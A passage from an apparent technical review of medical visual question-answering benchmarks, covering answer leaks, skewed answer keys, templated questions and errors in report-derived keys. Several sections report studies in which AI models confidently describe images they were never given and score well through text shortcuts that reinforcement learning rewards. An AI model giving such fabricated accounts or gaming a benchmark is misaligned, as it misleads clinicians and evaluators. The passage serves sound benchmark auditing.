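Text inside an image can also give away the answer. Wang and colleagues identified 65 questions, under 1% of the total, in which such text revealed or strongly suggested the correct answer. In one, the image included a table containing the answer's exact words, "dystrophic calcification". A model cited the table and answered correctly, but got the question wrong when given only the question's text. A no-image test would therefore count this question as requiring the image, even though the model had used the words in the table rather than a scan.

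Arrows and circles are more common, and they point to the abnormality so the model doesn't have to find it. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the images for 200 questions, accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 0.05 for GPT-5.4. Authors add these marks for readers of journals and textbooks, so the marks are probably a smaller problem in datasets that use scans taken directly from hospital records.

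Using images as the answer options prevents many of the verbal leaks. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese licensing examinations, has 185 multiple-choice questions of this type, and an automated search found no stem that described the individual options. But the images can still give away the answer. In one question from the MedQA-MM audit, the task is to choose the X-ray that best shows a genetic bone disease. A Qwen3-VL model that was not given the question text picked the correct X-ray because it contained a metal rod from earlier surgery.

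### Questions built from templates

Test makers can avoid most wording that gives away the answer by not using a language model to write the questions. For RadImageNet-VQA, released in December 2025, Butsanets and colleagues instead used templates such as "What pathology is shown in this scan of {anatomy}?" The body part and the pathology come from the experts' labels, and the answer options come from the same list of labels.

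The distractors are other pathologies of the same body part, so a model can't rule them out just by recognizing the body part. Every question about pathology also includes "no pathology seen" as an option. Because a label can be the correct answer for one image and a distractor for another, its length or style doesn't show whether it is correct.

Without the images, the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to about 25%, the same as chance. On the open-ended questions, they scored 2% to 10%, compared with 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two older sets with less uniform wording. A model can answer some of the older questions from knowledge of anatomy, such as one about where the left renal vein connects, because in nearly every patient it connects to the inferior vena cava.

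Butsanets and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that their question set is free of linguistic shortcuts. Without an image, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen". That answer is correct for the 28.1% of images that are normal, so this strategy scores slightly above chance on the pathology questions. Some question stems also name the body part, and another medical model, Lingshu-7B, often responded with a common disease of that part, such as pneumonia for the lung. Butsanets and colleagues describe this as a "narrow band of text-based shortcuts".

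Even a templated yes/no question has to name the finding, and the name can prompt a "yes". *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text-only model scored 91.8% on a group of chest X-ray questions in which every named finding was present, but 46.4% on a group with a more even mix of present and absent findings. RadImageNet-VQA reduces this problem by asking about both present and absent pathologies.

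Using templates has drawbacks. Each image has only one pathology label, although a patient can have several conditions, so a distractor may also be true. Some of the 97 pathology categories are broad, such as "liver disease" and "bowel abnormality". The questions cover the body part, whether anything is abnormal and which pathology is present, but not how large a lesion is, how severe it is or whether it has grown. Models receive a single flat image rather than the full scan. Butsanets and colleagues acknowledge that the programmed questions may not reflect how clinicians speak and reason.

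Even when questions are written from fixed templates, a model's score can depend heavily on which template is used. For pathologies that were absent, GPT-5 answered 73.7% of questions correctly when the template was "Are there signs of {pathology}?", but only 8.4% when it was "Is there evidence of {pathology} in this image?". The two templates were used with different images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to phrasing.

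A hospital that has reports but no expert image labels can still write questions from templates, as Liu and colleagues do for the schema-driven questions in the UCSF cancer benchmark. Because the values in their schema come from the radiologist's text, it can include details that RadImageNet-VQA lacks.

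## How a question set rewards shortcuts

Even when every question has a neutral stem, well-matched options and a correct answer key, a model can score better than chance without the image by using patterns that appear only across many questions. For example, most of the correct answers in a set may be "no", or one diagnosis may usually be correct whenever it is an option.

### Skewed answers

If the correct answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions is "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 80%, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that examines every image and answers correctly 75% of the time, whether or not the finding is present, ranks below it.

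One remedy is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer then scores (0 + 100) / 2, or 50%, while the model that examines the images still scores 75%.

Balanced accuracy still rewards shortcuts if some findings are much more common than others. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions ask about a common finding, and the correct answer to 15 of them is "yes". The other 80 ask about a rare finding, and the correct answer to 5 of them is "yes". A model that always answers "yes" for the common finding and "no" for the rare one gets 90 questions right without using the images. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" and on those with the answer "no", is about 84%. To remove this advantage, test makers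 have to calculate balanced accuracy for each finding separately, or include as many patients with each finding as without it.

Lotfinia and colleagues balanced part of their chest X-ray test in this way, using 50 patients with and 50 without each of 13 findings. On that part, a text-only version of MedGemma had a balanced accuracy of 49.5%, no better than chance. On all 2,548 questions, which include less balanced groups, its plain accuracy was 55.3%, higher than that of two vision-language models that received the X-rays. One of these, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question it answered. Its plain accuracy on the questions about whether a finding was present was 59.7%, but its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

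The answers to the UCSF brain questions may be skewed too. Liu and colleagues found that frontier models scored up to 17 points above chance without the images on the schema-driven questions, about 92% of which are yes/no. A model could gain all 17 points by always giving the more common answer, if that answer were right for about 68% of the yes/no questions. An imbalance of that size is plausible, since every patient in the set has a glioma, a type of brain tumor, and was scanned before surgery. Liu and colleagues mention skewed frequencies as a possible cause, along with other cues in the question text, but they did not establish which was responsible.

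Knowing how often each answer occurs also helps when the answer is a name instead of "yes" or "no". When Butsanets and colleagues asked the medical model Lingshu-7B about body parts without showing it the images, it gave "abdomen", "chest" and "liver" too often, in line with how common they are in the dataset. Physicians rightly use frequencies too, because a common disease is usually a better guess than a rare one. But a model that relies on frequencies alone will be wrong about unusual patients, for whom the scan matters most.

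### The generator's habits

A language model that writes thousands of questions also introduces its own patterns in how often each answer is correct. Suppose many questions in a set ask which finding is present, always with four options. "Pleural effusion" is an option in 400 questions and the correct answer in 200, while "pneumomediastinum" (air in the center of the chest) is an option in 300 and correct in 6. If the options were chosen without a pattern, each would be correct about 25% of the times it appeared. A model trained on enough of these questions will tend to choose pleural effusion, and it will usually be right.

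When questions are generated from reports, the correct answers are likely to follow a pattern that the distractors don't. The correct answers come from the fairly short list of common findings that radiologists write about, while the distractors can come from anywhere in the generator's medical knowledge. In ReXVQA, GPT-4o had to supply many of the distractors itself. For questions about which finding is absent, the correct answers are probably mostly findings that radiologists routinely rule out, such as pneumothorax.

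Repeated wording patterns can also create shortcuts. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists twelve kinds of fault in questions that a language model wrote for data science courses. In one of them, every distractor contains a negation and the correct answer does not. A single question like this does little harm, but if the generator repeats the pattern across a large set, a model can learn to score higher by avoiding options with negations. A reviewer who reads one question at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

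### A text-only model trained on ReXVQA

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can answer such questions from their text alone. It started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters. The model came out in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

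Asadi and colleagues took 100,000 questions from ReXVQA's public training set, removed the images and trained the model on three passes through the remaining text. They adjusted only a small number of added weights and did all the work on one desktop machine. They tested the model on ReXVQA's public test questions and on its private test set.

On the held-out test, the model outscored every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiology readers' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations for its answers, which Asadi and colleagues describe as comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. They describe no blinded comparison of the explanations, so that claim has less support than the score.

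Keeping the test set private did not prevent this result. Privacy keeps the test questions out of a model's training data, but they share a source and a style with the public questions, so a model can learn patterns from the public questions and use them on the private ones.

The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions in the style of the test, but Asadi and colleagues did not give the other models this training. The ranking therefore does not show that a small text-only model is better at radiology than the frontier models, or that the frontier models did not use the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues do not report results for a vision-language model trained on the same questions with their images. Such a model might have scored even higher, and the difference between the two trained models' scores would have shown how much the images add.

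The frontier models may have had some exposure to public question sets, though. When Asadi and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Pro without images on two other public sets, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, adding a sentence to the prompt that named the set raised its accuracy on both. This suggests that the model had learned something about these sets in training.

The text-only model never received an image, so its entire ReXVQA score came from text. Any other model could in principle earn the same score in the same way. A score at or below that level is therefore not by itself evidence that a model read the images, though the model may have done so.

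The experiment does not show which patterns the model used. Asadi and colleagues attribute the score to hidden cues in the text and the structure of the benchmark. Real disease frequencies, ordinary medical knowledge and individual questions that leak their answers would also have helped the model.

Other developers also train on ReXVQA, since its public training portion has more than 570,000 questions. *DiCT* (2026) presents a method for training models to interpret X-rays. The method's last stage trains on ReXVQA's measurement questions, and the test uses 1,547 ReXVQA questions about identifying abnormalities. That stage raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy only from 66.90% to 67.74%, a difference that may be due to chance. Practice on one type of ReXVQA question may therefore help little with another, as one would expect if each type had its own patterns.

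### Describing an image that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues found that reading a model's explanations often fails to reveal that it answered from text alone, because a model given no image may still describe visual details of one, with no sign of doubt. They call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input.

To measure how often it happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. They sent each question without an image and, in the main experiment, without any further instructions. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 then judged whether the response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty:

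mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that mention the missing image or express uncertainty

The average rate across categories was above 60% for every frontier model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most rates rose to 90–100%. The models invented specific details. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

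The average is more reliable than the results for single categories, which are based on ten questions each. Asadi and colleagues also saw fewer mirages in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that testers use. But stating in the prompt that there was one attachment raised the chat interfaces' mirage rates to similar levels.

Newer models also answer questions without the right image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on questions from ten sets, including ReXVQA. Each question was run with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind and a black image. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image. Counting only inputs with a wrong or black image, the rates are about 76% to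 100%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Phantom-0, which used no images. Developers have since released newer models.

When a model describes a medical image it was never given (a mirage), it tends to report disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a description and final diagnosis of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and told it that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered normal results. These diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The request may partly explain this, since people seldom ask for a final diagnosis when nothing is wrong.

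In yes/no tests the bias can go the other way. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The vision-language models that normally used the image then answered "no" to every question about a finding that they answered. Gemma-4-26B often declined, typically writing "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The text-only MedGemma answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. Either tendency can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the set's answer key is mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

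### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Standard training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the reference answer. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest average penalty that a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it, where H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. The cost of ignoring the image is the difference between them:

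I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Once the question is known, a perfect reading of the image adds 1 bit of information if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. It adds at most 0.72 bits if one answer is right 80% of the time, and at most 0.29 bits if one is right 95% of the time. A skewed question set therefore rewards a model for guessing and reduces what it can gain by learning to use images.

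Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so nothing in training determines how the model should respond to one. They suggest that it responds as if it had the most likely image for the question. That image often shows disease, because people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy.

Their remedy was to train models on each question four times: with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the models sometimes declined even when they had the right image. In four training runs of one model, they did so for 3.5–25% of the valid images.

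The blank and wrong images produced most of the improvement. Based on their theory, Ahmed and colleagues also tried an extra penalty for ignoring the image, but alone it barely changed the mirage rate. These results support their point about gaps in the training data more than the one about the size of the penalty.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a model's behavior from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They labeled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said that it could not answer. To keep the probes from relying on the topic or wording,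 they compared paraphrases of the same question that had led to different labels.

On questions from VQA-RAD, simple probes of the activations passed between the model's layers identified the correct label 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%, so the activations seem to contain some information about mirages that the text does not. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%, but these scores are less impressive than they look because the labels also come from comparing responses with and without the image.

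Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally. If they are right, cleaning up the wording of questions would prevent only the text-based kind. Their evidence is correlational, and their labels are imperfect because a model may read an image correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

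### When the questions become the reward

Developers also use medical question sets to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program compares them with the answer key, and training makes the answers that match more likely. For the medical model *InfiMed2* (2026), 90% of the reward is for matching the key and 10% is for following the required format. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model read the scan or relied on a pattern in the text.

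Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how this affects a model's use of images. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model: one with no medical training, one trained by reinforcement learning on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and one trained by reinforcement learning on PMC-VQA, a set of questions with images from medical literature. They tested each version on 100 questions from each of four sets (PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD), with the right image, a plain gray image or a random other image from the same set. None of these sets uses questions written from radiologists' reports.

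Zafar and colleagues used these measures, among others:

- visual reliance score: accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with a random other image
- blank drop: accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the gray image
- image sensitivity: how often the answer changes when a random other image replaces the right one
- hallucinated visual reasoning rate: how often the model describes something in the image but gives the same answer with a random other image

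| Measure | No medical training | Trained on text-only questions | Trained on questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Blank drop | 13.0 points | 11.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

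Zafar and colleagues conclude that training on questions with images raised accuracy but weakened the model's use of images. The main evidence for this in the overall results is the fall in image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%. The gain in accuracy and the changes in the visual reliance score and blank drop are small enough that they could be due to chance in a sample of 400 questions.

Image sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Zafar and colleagues take the 39.8% to mean that about 60% of answers make no use of the image, but a model can use an image and still have no reason to change its answer. If "no" is the right answer for 80% of patients, a flawless reader given another patient's scan at random would change the answer only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by also choosing replacement X-rays for which the right answer is known to be the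 opposite.

Some changes of answer are weak evidence of whether a model reads the image. Zafar and colleagues also report how often the random image turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. Subtracting both rates from image sensitivity leaves the rate of switches from one wrong answer to another, which fell from about 7% of questions to 3%. That drop accounts for roughly half of the fall in image sensitivity.

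The results for PMC-VQA are stronger evidence because the third version of the model had trained on questions from that set. The table compares that version with the one that had no medical training.

| Image shown with PMC-VQA questions | No medical training | Trained on PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right image | 50% | 57% |
| Gray image | 29% | 48% |
| Random other image | 25% | 44% |

On PMC-VQA, training raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image but by 19 points with a gray image in its place. Training did not raise gray-image accuracy on the other three sets, so the model seems to have learned patterns particular to PMC-VQA's text, much as Asadi and colleagues' model did with ReXVQA. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each set had only 100 questions.

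Results on VQA-RAD were more mixed. Both trained versions scored 63%, up from 54%. The version trained on text-only questions still scored 51% with the gray image. The version trained with images changed its answers less often than the untrained model when given a random image (29% of the time, down from 43%). But the right image contributed more to its accuracy after training, as shown by increases in its visual reliance score from 9 to 17 points and its blank drop from 10 to 19.

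On PathVQA, the version trained on text-only questions scored 56% with the right images and 65% with random ones, a visual reliance score of −9 points. This estimate is among the least certain in the study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −21 to +5, so the wrong images may not have helped at all.

Some developers now describe their own results more cautiously. *SIVA-RL* (2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method meant to make models respond to relevant changes in an image. It reports gains on medical questions but does not claim they prove that the model reads images better, because the questions often include clinical text and laboratory results that a model could use instead. It recommends checking whether such gains remain when the model receives only the text or a blank image.

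## How the answer key can be wrong

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of models that use the image, whereas leaks and shortcuts raise the scores of models that don't. When radiologists first reviewed 120 of the questions that GPT-4o had written for ReXVQA, Pal and colleagues recorded four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Share of questions | Effect on a model that reads the X-ray correctly |
|---|---|---|
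| Several options are correct | 10.8% | It may pick a correct option and get no point |
| The question includes an unnecessary comparison | 6.7% | It may need an earlier X-ray that it doesn't have |
| The question needs changes to be clinically valid | 5.0% | Depends on the change |
| The question contains findings that are not in the report | 3.3% | It may lose a point for not finding something that isn't there |

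If no question had more than one fault, about a quarter of the sample was faulty. The sample is small, so the true share of questions with several correct answers could have been from about 6% to 18%. These figures describe a draft that Pal and colleagues later revised. None of the four categories covers mistakes in the reports.

### Findings that the report omits

Questions that ask which finding is absent, like item C, most often had several correct answers. A four-option question of this kind needs three findings that the patient does have as distractors, but few chest X-ray reports list three abnormalities. The generator therefore adds findings that the report doesn't mention, and the patient often doesn't have those either, which makes them correct answers too.

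Some reports mention almost nothing. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a study of emergency department X-rays, the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words. Researchers who turn reports into labels usually treat an unmentioned finding as absent. *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* did this with reports from MIMIC-CXR. For the main findings in that study, 82% to 100% of the "not present" labels came from reports that didn't mention the finding, rather than from reports that ruled it out.

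Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this convention gives the wrong answer. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, they had two radiologists label X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and compared the labels with the original reports.

| Finding | Of the X-rays that showed the finding, how many had reports that omitted it | Of the reports that omitted the finding, how many had X-rays that showed it |
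|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The last column gives the error rate, between 7% and 20%, for a test maker who writes "absent" for every unmentioned finding. The errors all fall on patients who have the finding. For an enlarged heart, the key would be right for most patients but wrong for nearly half of those with the condition. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it definite or probable, so a stricter definition would give lower rates. They also cite a reason for the omissions, which is that the radiologist may not mention the heart when physicians in intensive care order an X-ray to check the position of a tube or other device.

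Knee scans show a different pattern. In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, Kooklan (2026) analyzed data from a Radiological Society of North America competition. Two specialists and an adjudicator had labeled 12 findings in 58 MRI studies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had separately extracted the same findings from the reports. The table totals Kooklan's counts across all 12 findings.

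| The finding in the report | Number | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as present | 210 | 44 (21%) |
| Stated as absent | 310 | 44 (14%) |
| Not mentioned, so treated as absent | 176 | 30 (17%) |
| Total | 696 | 118 (17%) |

If a test maker had used only the findings that the reports mention, 88 of the 520 keys would have been wrong, which is also 17%. Avoiding unmentioned findings would therefore not have made these keys more accurate. Abnormal findings were more common in these 58 studies than in the rest of the competition's data, so the 17% is not a general rate for knee reports. It also includes any mistakes that Claude Opus 4.5 made in reading the reports, which were in at least nine languages.

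### Information that the model doesn't receive

Supplying the earlier X-ray would often, but not always, make a question like item B answerable. Radiologists typically write follow-up reports as comparisons, according to *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026), and some of the comparisons in that paper's dataset may refer to visits whose scans are missing from it.

Other answers depend on test results that don't appear in the image. Pathologists reviewed questions that Zhang and colleagues had imported into the CleanSlide pathology set and found some about cancer stage, molecular subtype and treatment that nobody could answer from the tissue alone. These made up a small fraction of the set, and leaving them out barely changed the models' accuracy.

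Test makers can filter out questions that obviously depend on more than the images. In *UCSF-PDGM-VQA*, Ghosh, Lateef and colleagues (2026) present 2,387 questions that GPT-4o wrote from reports on brain tumor scans. They told GPT-4o to avoid clinical history and disease progression, had GPT-5.2 check the questions, and removed those containing words such as "recurrent" and "postsurgical". A neuroradiology fellow (a radiologist in specialist training) then judged only one of 75 questions unanswerable. But if a radiologist wrote "pneumonia" partly because of a blood test that the report doesn't mention, a keyword filter can't detect that the diagnosis depends on more than the X-ray.

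Even a perfect reader can only guess at unanswerable questions, so they limit its score. If 6.7% of the four-option questions in a set were unanswerable, a perfect reader would score about 95%. A model that guesses from the text would do at least as well on those questions, and better if it knows, for example, that effusions usually shrink with treatment.

### Hedged findings

The answer key for a hedged finding, such as the "possible" congestion in the MIMIC-CXR report, depends on the rule the test maker chooses. In the screening study that reproduces this report, Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to count "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" as disease. This makes sense for screening, where missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Another test maker could reasonably count only definite findings, which would reverse the answer for the same report.

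The key also depends on which radiologist wrote the report. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that more conservative radiologists tend to label a finding "uncertain" where others would label it "positive". It therefore asks radiologists to choose among five levels, from confidently present to confidently absent, and to record separately whether the report mentions the finding. It then merges the five levels into positive, negative and unclear.

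Reducing a report to "yes" or "no" can discard useful information. In the knee data, the reports recorded arthritis behind the kneecap in only 10 of the 21 knees where the experts saw it. Claude Opus 4.5 also estimated the probability of this arthritis from each report. Its median estimate was 0.18 for the other 11 knees and 0.07 for knees without the arthritis. The reports on those 11 knees apparently contained weak hints of the condition, which an answer key of "absent" would lose.

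Words for severity cause similar trouble. Of the 75 questions that the fellow reviewed for Ghosh and colleagues, four asked for a choice among "mild", "moderate" and "severe" without a standard definition of the terms. Without one, two competent readers could agree on everything visible in the scan and still choose different answers.

### Mistakes and disagreements among radiologists

A generator can copy a report perfectly and still produce a wrong key if the radiologist was mistaken. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* compared the original reports on 243 CT scans with a second assessment by experts. In 24 cases (10%), the plan for managing a lung nodule was wrong or missing. Only four of these (2% of all scans) involved a nodule that the radiologist had failed to report. The 10% figure applies to questions about what should happen next, but the 2% is a better guide for questions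 about what a scan shows.

The error rate also varied with who wrote the report. Specialist radiologists made no errors in 46 reports, other radiologists at the hospital made seven in 80 (9%), and outside contractors made 17 in 116 (15%). Question sets built from different hospitals' reports may therefore have very different error rates.

Often nobody has made a clear mistake. The experts saw excess fluid in 35 of the 58 knees, but for 13 of these the report stated that there was none. Kooklan thinks the experts and the radiologists who wrote the reports most likely differed over how much fluid counts as an effusion. For bone bruises the disagreement was reversed, with reports of a bruise in 15 of the 39 knees where the experts saw none. The radiologists may have described swelling in the bone marrow that Claude Opus 4.5 recorded as a bruise, but Kooklan did not check the reports' wording.

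Radiologists can disagree even when they read the same report. In *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports* (2026), two experienced radiologists used written reports to assign ovarian and nearby lesions to standard risk categories. They agreed on 379 of 404 lesions (93.8%), so no language model could have matched both of them on every lesion. A third radiologist helped settle the disagreements.

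The fellow who answered questions for Ghosh and colleagues matched the key 87.88% of the time. The sample was small, so the true rate could be from about 78% to 94%. The mismatches may be errors by the fellow, the reporting radiologist or GPT-4o, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

### Errors by the language model

For the screening study, a radiologist labeled 210 reports as "diseased" or "no disease", and GPT-4o agreed on 195 of them (92.9%). In 12 of its 15 errors, GPT-4o labeled a report "no disease" when the radiologist labeled it "diseased". Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025), in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, found that GPT-4 extracted 52 diagnoses from brain MRI reports with an average accuracy of 94.0%, which they describe as comparable to expert annotators.

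The error rate may be lower when a language model can choose which findings to ask about. Of the 500 question-answer pairs that experts reviewed for *CliQ-RRG*, ten (2%) had substantive errors, including one with the wrong side of the body and one with the wrong severity.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but better extraction can't correct the report itself. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) measured the two problems separately. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives that are labeled positive. On whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, the software of the time scored 83% against experts' readings of the reports. A perfect language model would have scored 100%, but those expert readings scored only 69% against experts'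 readings of the images.

### Findings on slices that the model doesn't receive

An answer key can be right about the whole scan but wrong about the slices the model receives. *PerFact* (2026) describes a brain MRI study with 496 slices, of which the model gets three. If a small lesion appears only on the other 493, a model that reports no lesion is marked wrong even though it read its input correctly.

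Ghosh and colleagues used a program that outlines tumors to select the slices with the most tumor. These slices suit questions about the tumor, but not all of their questions. One asks where there is mucosal thickening in the sinuses, which lie behind the face and forehead. A slice through a tumor near the top of the brain would not show the sinuses. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, answered this question correctly.

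Adding slices helped one of the two models that could accept several at once. MedGemma-1.5-4B's accuracy rose from 43.4% with one slice to 51.2% with up to 23, while GPT-5-mini's rose only from 19.9% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. These figures come from tests with the answer options shuffled, because GPT-4o had put the correct answer first in 84.7% of the questions.

*Confident but Unreliable* (2026) avoids the problem by making a separate key for each slice. Its 4,032 brain MRI slices come from scans on which the tumors had already been outlined. If the outline doesn't reach a slice, the key for that slice is "no tumor", even though the patient has a tumor. The method needs an outline of every finding it tests, which reports don't provide.

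### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the keys are wrong. The model gets a point in two situations:

- It answers correctly and the key is right. This happens in a share a(1 − e) of questions.
- It answers incorrectly, the key is wrong, and the two happen to match. If *s* is the probability that a wrong answer matches a wrong key, this happens in a share (1 − a)es.

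Adding these gives the accuracy that the tester observes:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)es

If a question has four options and the model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the chance *s* that a wrong answer matches a wrong key is 1/3. With 10% of keys wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 86%. A model with a true accuracy of 85% scores about 77%, and a model that is always right scores 90%.

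The gap between the two models' scores shrinks from 10 points to less than 9, so a tester needs more questions to tell them apart. Their ranking stays the same as long as the errors in the answer key are random.

The formula can also estimate true accuracy from an observed score, but only if the tester knows how many keys are wrong. An observed score of 77% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 81% if 5% of keys are wrong, 85% if 10% are wrong, and 92% if 17% are wrong, as in the knee data. Most test makers don't publish a key error rate measured against the images, so readers usually can't make this correction.

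The formula assumes that each question has exactly one correct option and that errors in the key are independent of the model's answers. Item C can violate the first assumption, in which case a perfect reader choosing at random among its three correct options would match the key only a third of the time. Omissions often violate the second.

### Errors that match common expectations

Most people don't have an enlarged heart, so a model that can't read X-rays will do well on questions about it by always answering "no". If a radiologist leaves an enlarged heart out of the report and the test maker marks it absent, the model's wrong answer is counted as correct.

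In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 30 have enlarged hearts, but the reports don't mention the enlargement for 13 of those 30, close to the rate that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. The table compares a model that reads 95% of the X-rays correctly with one that always answers "no".

| Answer key | Model that reads X-rays | Model that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 70% |
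| 13% wrong at random | 83% | 65% |
| 13 enlarged hearts marked "no" | 83% | 83% |

Random errors lower both models' scores. Omissions lower the reader's score by the same amount but raise the guesser's, so the two models look equally good. Balanced accuracy would still distinguish them, at about 88% for the reader and 50% for the guesser.

An answer key made from reports can also favor models that do use the image, if they learned from the same kind of reports. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted mentions of a finding from 10% to 30% of the training reports that contained it. Models trained in a standard way on the altered reports missed the finding more often as the share of deletions grew. Such a model tends to omit what radiologists omit, and those omissions count as correct when the key is made from reports.

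Kooklan found a small effect of this kind in the knee data. Radiologists at some hospitals mention certain findings more often than radiologists at others, and the make of the scanner partly indicates where a scan comes from. Kooklan adjusted the models' predictions according to how often reports from each group of scanners mentioned a finding. Agreement was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the finding above one without it. Agreement with the reports rose by 0.003, while agreement with the experts changed by between −0.003 and +0.002. A developer with only the reports to check against would have kept the adjustment, although it did not clearly make the predictions more accurate.

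### Other sources for the key

Follow-up and further tests can show whether the radiologist was right. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real cases, bases its answers on what happened to the patient. A biopsy can also confirm or rule out a suspected cancer, and a CT scan can check the reading of a chest X-ray.

Biopsies and CT scans can show things that the image in the question doesn't. In one case from the emergency department study, a 35-year-old man's X-ray showed an apparently enlarged heart, and a CT scan confirmed fluid around it. "Fluid around the heart" would be the better diagnosis, but it would be an unfair answer key if the X-ray can't distinguish the fluid from an enlarged heart. Physicians also don't order biopsies and CT scans for everyone, so a test limited to patients who had them would contain a higher proportion of serious and puzzling cases than usual.

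Having several radiologists read each image keeps the answer key closer to what is visible in the image. CheXpert's test set contains 500 X-rays labeled by a majority vote of five radiologists. If each radiologist were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In practice, their mistakes are related because some findings, such as a faint nodule, are hard for everyone to see. Cost is the main obstacle to using several readers. Only 58 of the 4,407 knee studies released for training in the competition had expert labels. A consensus label can also hide how much the readers disagreed. The competition's organizers released only the final labels, so Kooklan could not tell how much of the gap between the reports and the expert labels was ordinary disagreement among readers.

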